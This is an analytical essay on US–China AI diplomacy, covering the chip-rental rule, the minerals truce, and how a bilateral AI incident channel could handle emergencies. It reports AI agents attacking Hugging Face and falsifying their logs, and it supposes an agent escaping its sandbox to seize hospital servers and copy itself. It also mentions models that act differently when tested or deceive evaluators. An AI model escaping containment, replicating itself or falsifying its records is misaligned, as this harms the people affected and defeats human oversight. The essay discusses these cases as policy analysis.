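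But Trump had been involved in the rule. The National Security Council works for the president, and the government published the rule on the day he met Xi. Bessent said afterwards that all officials were following Trump's instructions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. So Beijing probably trusted Trump only enough to hope that he would enforce the rule gently or bargain over it. His support for Huang gave that hope some basis.

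China's mineral exports made it easier for Beijing to wait. China produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36 per cent of its antimony, according to US government estimates for 2025. Beijing knew from the previous year's trade war that export controls could make Washington back down, so it could delay using them without appearing weak. It also had reason to delay. Garcia Herrero thought that new rare-earth controls would destroy the truce, and they would have given American manufacturers another reason to find suppliers elsewhere.

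Xi also had domestic political reasons to avoid a crisis. China's Communist Party was due to hold a leadership congress in 2027, at which observers expected him to win a fourth term. The authorities announced an investigation of another member of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, on the same day they extended the minerals pause. These circumstances help explain why Xi wanted calm throughout the autumn, but they explain little about why Beijing chose this particular response, because a leader facing a congress might also want to look tough.

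Zhao Minghao of Fudan University best described Beijing's response. He said China was keeping the AI dispute from spilling over into the truce, which he called compartmentalising, and denied that it was rewarding Nvidia for bringing back Huang. He added that Beijing kept a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip restriction went further. This description fits Beijing's actions, since it extended the minerals pause and published an account of the summit that did not mention chips. It fits Beijing's public statements less well, because both ministries had linked the two issues by saying that the rule violated the understandings behind the truce, though Beijing put off acting on that link.

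There may have been a simpler reason for the policy Zhao describes, though. The rule had barely begun to hurt anyone. Investors expected damage, and Chinese AI shares slumped, but data centres could keep serving their existing Chinese customers until February while they applied for licences. Zhou said China's response would depend on how much the American measures harmed Chinese companies, and in November nobody knew how many licences BIS would approve, how strictly it would check data centres or whether a court would block the rule.

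This explanation, together with Beijing's wish to protect the truce, fits the evidence best. It also makes the restraint a weaker test of the AI Dialogue. Beijing had another reason to wait, since the presidents were still due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December. The most informative period would come in early 2027, when the truce was due to expire and data centres would need licences to keep their largest Chinese customers.

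### Congress and the rival groupings

Trump could not promise Beijing that Congress would be equally patient. The Republicans had lost the midterm elections, and the new Congress was due to take office in January. William Yang of the International Crisis Group said Democrats were signalling that they would press the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on advanced chips. Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, had already welcomed the rental rule. Lawmakers were also close to a deal to ban Chinese cars from the United States.

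If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the rental rule would have the clear legal basis it lacked. Depending on its terms, the law could also make it harder for Trump to relax restrictions in return for concessions from Xi, which would weaken Beijing's strategy of managing disputes through Trump. The administration could also strain relations with more tariffs, which might follow from an investigation of Chinese industrial overcapacity that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, expected to finish by the end of the year.

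Washington and Beijing were meanwhile recruiting other countries. Pax Silica, an American-led group with 26 signatories, aims to secure the AI supply chain and reduce its members' dependence on China. Ten of the signatories signed a new declaration on 15 November, the day before the rental rule. China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai in July. It has 37 members, mostly developing countries, and promotes wider access to AI.

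An editorial in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, compared Pax Silica and WAICO to NATO and the Warsaw Pact but acknowledged that the comparison was weak. Pax Silica is a non-binding declaration, and Kazakhstan has joined both groups. Days after the American declaration, Australia agreed to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety. These countries are reluctant to choose sides, and the rental rule makes that choice harder to avoid. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, which belong to WAICO, and Singapore, which belongs to Pax Silica, now need American licences for most advanced chips. BIS has warned that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, so disputes over how these governments police their data centres could reach the US–China talks even if neither Washington nor Beijing issues another rule.

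## What the dialogue and incident channel need in order to last

Nine days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York non-profit, what he wanted from the AI Dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sputnik adds that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two countries. Both governments need officials assigned to do this work between summits, and by the time of the Shenzhen meeting neither had publicly named any.

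### Testing and human control

Testing is probably the easiest place to begin. *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (China Daily, 2026) reports remarks by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment at a Brookings event in October. He suggested that experts could compare how they judge the risk of losing control of a model, how they test a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, and how they build a sandbox (a closed test environment) that contains it. Sheehan thought such exchanges could make both countries' systems safer without binding either country to limits. Neither government gains much if the other's agents escape, so this subject should cause less suspicion than most.

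Tests of dangerous skills are harder to share. A good test of whether a model can break into a power station reveals what the tester knows about breaking into power stations. Officials could avoid this problem for a while by discussing containment methods and leaving out results for particular models.

To keep human judgment in command, the two sides must first say which decisions they mean. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. He said there were still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Officers from both countries could work through invented scenarios without revealing secrets, but the defence ministries would have to take part, and trade negotiators run the dialogue.

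### From a company's logs to the other government

The incident channel would have to handle emergencies like this hypothetical one. An American company is testing an AI agent when the agent escapes its sandbox and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China. It takes over the hospital's servers to run copies of itself, so doctors can no longer open patient records and the hospital starts turning ambulances away. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

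A company has to notice an incident before it can warn anyone. Developers keep logs of what their agents do, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified theirs. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public. The hospital in Chengdu couldn't wait a week for a warning. Many Chinese developers would be even less likely to notice, because they publish their models for anyone to download and cannot see what the copies do. The victim may well know first, so the channel has to carry questions as well as warnings.

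The company then has to tell its own government. Paul Triolo, the technology policy specialist, told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents at home. American federal law has no such general requirement. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the California law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, so the company in the invented case might not have to report it until a patient was harmed. The state may pass a report on to Washington but doesn't have to.

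China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours. Those rules suit a hospital whose network is under attack better than a developer whose agent is attacking someone abroad. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that China's binding rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public. A model still under test could fall outside them, although escapes are most likely during testing. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from a Chinese standards committee, describes models that deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, but it is only guidance.

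Next, officials have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to tell the other country about. The two governments have published no threshold, and the experts' suggestions would lead to different decisions. Triolo's likely trigger, an agent getting into a computer system without permission, would cover the Chengdu intrusion from the start, while Chan's standard would cover it only once it had done serious harm. The lower threshold gives earlier warning, but agents might set it off so often that officials stopped paying attention.

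Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction helps in planning a response but would make a poor threshold, because in the first hours nobody may know whether an intrusion was deliberate. In 2015 the two countries made an agreement that also depended on intent, promising not to steal trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel calls that promise short-lived and unenforceable, and points out that neither side trusts the other to judge intent.

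Officials could apply a threshold more easily if it depended on what they can observe, such as which kind of system the agent entered and whether it is still active. Sisson proposes that the two governments quickly involve their leaders if an incident affects nuclear command and control or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff could handle most other cases, including the hospital incident, unless patients began to die.

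The channel needs people to send and receive warnings. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked who would do this on each side, and neither government has said. Triolo thinks it would take dedicated technical staff, either in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulators. Sun Chenghao, the Tsinghua scholar, would like designated contact points, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Much of the Chinese working day falls at night in Washington, so both offices would need a night shift with permission to send a first message without consulting a minister.

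That message could be short. In the Chengdu case, it might state when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it was using, whether the company had stopped it, and that no American agency was operating it. The Chinese office would confirm receipt, compare the addresses with the hospital's traffic and report whether the intrusion had ended. If it hadn't, the company would know that it had missed a copy of the agent. The September agreement does not require either government to answer, and it sets no time limit.

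### Secrecy, disbelief and a declined call

A useful warning would often reveal sensitive information. To help the hospital protect itself, the Americans might have to say which software flaw the agent had exploited, and Chinese intelligence could then use the flaw elsewhere before anyone fixed it. Beijing would also learn that an American company had an agent capable of this and had failed to contain it. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two governments protected sensitive information.

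Chan has suggested starting with "selective sharing", in which officials exchange limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and add to it over time. They could, for example, write the warnings they would have wanted to send or receive about Hugging Face. They would give up almost nothing by doing this, and they would learn where their procedures differ. But they wouldn't learn whether either government would reveal a real secret to help a hospital in the other country.

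The government receiving a warning might also not believe it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that it was unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately. A denial alone would offer little assurance, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Trust is already low. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. If Washington assumes that Beijing knows what its companies are doing, it will be slow to believe that a Chinese company's agent got loose by accident.

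Information the other side can check would be more convincing. If the traffic from the listed addresses stopped at the minute the Americans had promised, Chinese technicians would have some evidence that the company could control the agent and was trying to stop it. They still couldn't be sure the escape was an accident, but for the first few hours, Beijing's belief that the attack is ending may be enough.

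A warning may also go unanswered, as Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin's call did during the balloon crisis of February 2023. Kimmel recounts that Austin used the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. China's defence ministry said several days later that the United States had used force and so had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing treated the crisis line much as it treats ordinary meetings, which it can refuse in protest.

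American officials also failed to reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, according to The Straits Times.

Both examples may make an AI channel look less promising than it is. In each, the United States had just used force and wanted to explain itself, so answering would have given China's leaders little except an explanation they didn't want to hear. A warning about Chengdu would contain information a Chinese hospital needed at once, so Beijing would have more reason to answer, though less during a crisis over Taiwan.

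The two governments could make silence less likely by agreeing that a duty officer will always confirm receipt of a message, without needing approval or saying anything else. They could also send each other regular test messages, as the operators of the Cold War hotline did. A failure to answer would then be a visible breach of the agreement. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS in Singapore, thinks both countries can easily set up a notification mechanism but doubts they would use it effectively. He has good reason to doubt it, since the telephone link was already in place in 2023.

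### Choosing an owner

Bessent and He Lifeng lead the AI Dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. Foreign ministries or AI safety institutes could run it instead, and the choice matters most if the trade talks fail.

| Owner | What the talks would gain | If the trade talks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury and trade officials | Leaders who can reach their presidents and who meet often for other reasons | The AI talks would probably stop too, or become something to bargain with |
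| Foreign ministries | Permanent staff, embassies and experience of crises | The talks could continue, but would remain exposed to disputes over Taiwan |
| AI safety institutes | People who test models and can understand an incident report | Technical contact could continue if political leaders allowed it |

Trade officials were probably the right people to start the talks. At the October event in Washington, Chan said that an official dialogue needed a "green light from the top in China", and He Lifeng is senior enough to assure Chinese agencies that they have it. Trade officials can also handle complaints about chips in their other meetings, where Kimmel thinks such complaints should stay.

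The trade negotiators had a crowded agenda that autumn. UDN reported in November that the two governments had set the next AI round for the 27th and were preparing it under the trade mechanism. Their teams had discussed the agenda and participants online and in person. Neither government had announced this much in September, and neither has publicly confirmed that the round took place.

China's AI talks with Britain show how a foreign ministry might run an AI dialogue. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that the ministry's arms-control chief, Sun Xiaobo, chaired a meeting in Beijing in May 2025 with the head of the British Foreign Office's international science department. Both sides brought officials from technical ministries. At the US–China talks in Geneva, by contrast, the Chinese chair had been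 responsible for overall relations with the United States. An arms-control official has more reason to keep to the subject, but the nuclear talks that Sun led with Washington in 2023 did not last. Britain is also an easier partner than the United States because it has far less power over China's supply of AI chips.

Safety institutes have the most suitable staff but the least authority. The American one, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, as is BIS, which writes the export rules. Its Chinese counterparts might reasonably wonder whether anything they said about a model would be used in the next rule. A network of universities and research institutes represents China abroad on AI safety, but it is unclear whether any of them could order a company to stop an agent.

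The two governments could assign the dialogue and the incident channel to different officials. Bessent and He could keep the dialogue, where seniority helps, while technical offices ran the channel under a separate written agreement. If the trade truce collapsed, the political meetings might stop, but the channel's duty officers would still be under instructions to respond. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline separate from their arms talks, and it kept operating after those talks broke down in 1983.

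### Sun's test

Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that regular meetings between the presidents are worthwhile if they leave behind institutions that can settle disputes and so "reduce the need for presidential intervention". Trump took nearly the opposite view in Shenzhen, telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He may be right about the next year or two, but a channel that depends on the two men would be least reliable just after one of them leaves office.

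By Sun's test, the AI Dialogue had achieved little by the end of November, because it was still unclear after three summits what the incident channel covered and how it worked. Trade talks had advanced further. The Board of Trade, which also came out of the May summit, had the defined task of agreeing tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction and was preparing a working group on agriculture.

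The two militaries come closer to passing Sun's test. Their officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The Shenzhen summit was held on the same days, and the chip-rental rule took effect during that time. The officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and agreed on topics for a 2027 working group. They had met in Hawaii in May, and a separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington in early November.

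These meetings depend on the presidents too. The Chinese navy said the Shanghai talks were meant to carry out what the two leaders had agreed, and Beijing cancelled the same series in 2022. But when relations allow the officers to meet, they don't have to settle an agenda first. The AI Dialogue could easily copy this by ending every round with a date and a list of subjects for the next.

It would also need useful work to do between incidents. In Kimmel's poll, the veterans of official talks gave only two subjects better than even odds. One was nuclear risk, and the other was using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software, the freely shared code that both countries' banks and hospitals run. Kimmel warns that these repairs would require close cooperation. They would also give technical staff a reason to speak every week, so that in an emergency they would be calling people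 they already knew.

### What unofficial talks can keep alive

Scholars and former officials can keep meeting when governments stop. Diplomats call these meetings Track II dialogues. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, counts 12 of them on AI between China and the West, according to Kimmel. By 2026, R. David Edelman, an American participant who spoke to Brookings, had spent seven years in one on AI and national security, which is longer than the governments have talked about AI.

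Some of these groups have done work that the official channel needs. More than 30 Chinese and American participants, including Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, met in Dubai in November 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025) reports that they discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers, worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side means by "loss of control". Officials writing a threshold for incidents would have to do all of this, and could save months by starting from the group's work.

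Another group, made up of former officials and experts, met in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, the week of the Busan truce. They even discussed semiconductors, among other subjects, and produced a written agreement, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025).

It is much harder to show that governments have used any of this, and there is no documented case of either government taking a proposal for the AI Dialogue from an unofficial meeting. Bessent chose to speak to the National Committee in November 2026, so senior officials at least pay attention to the organisation. The aims he described there also resemble those in an essay that Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre behind the Dubai meeting, had published in *Foreign Policy* by early September. She argued that official talks could manage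 shared risks, build technical confidence and keep AI competition from causing a crisis. But other experts were making similar arguments by then, and Bessent had his own reasons for concern after Mythos and the summer's incidents.

Participants in unofficial AI talks may also be too hopeful about what governments will accept. In Kimmel's poll, they rated nearly every subject as more feasible than veterans of official talks did. The veterans had seen more negotiations fail, though some of their pessimism may come from disputes that had nothing to do with AI.

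Unofficial talks are therefore useful for keeping definitions, drafts and personal contacts in reserve, but they are a poor substitute for the incident channel. If the official line went unanswered in the Chengdu case, a scholar might get a message to someone in Beijing within the hour, but only the US government could say with authority that it was not behind the attack.
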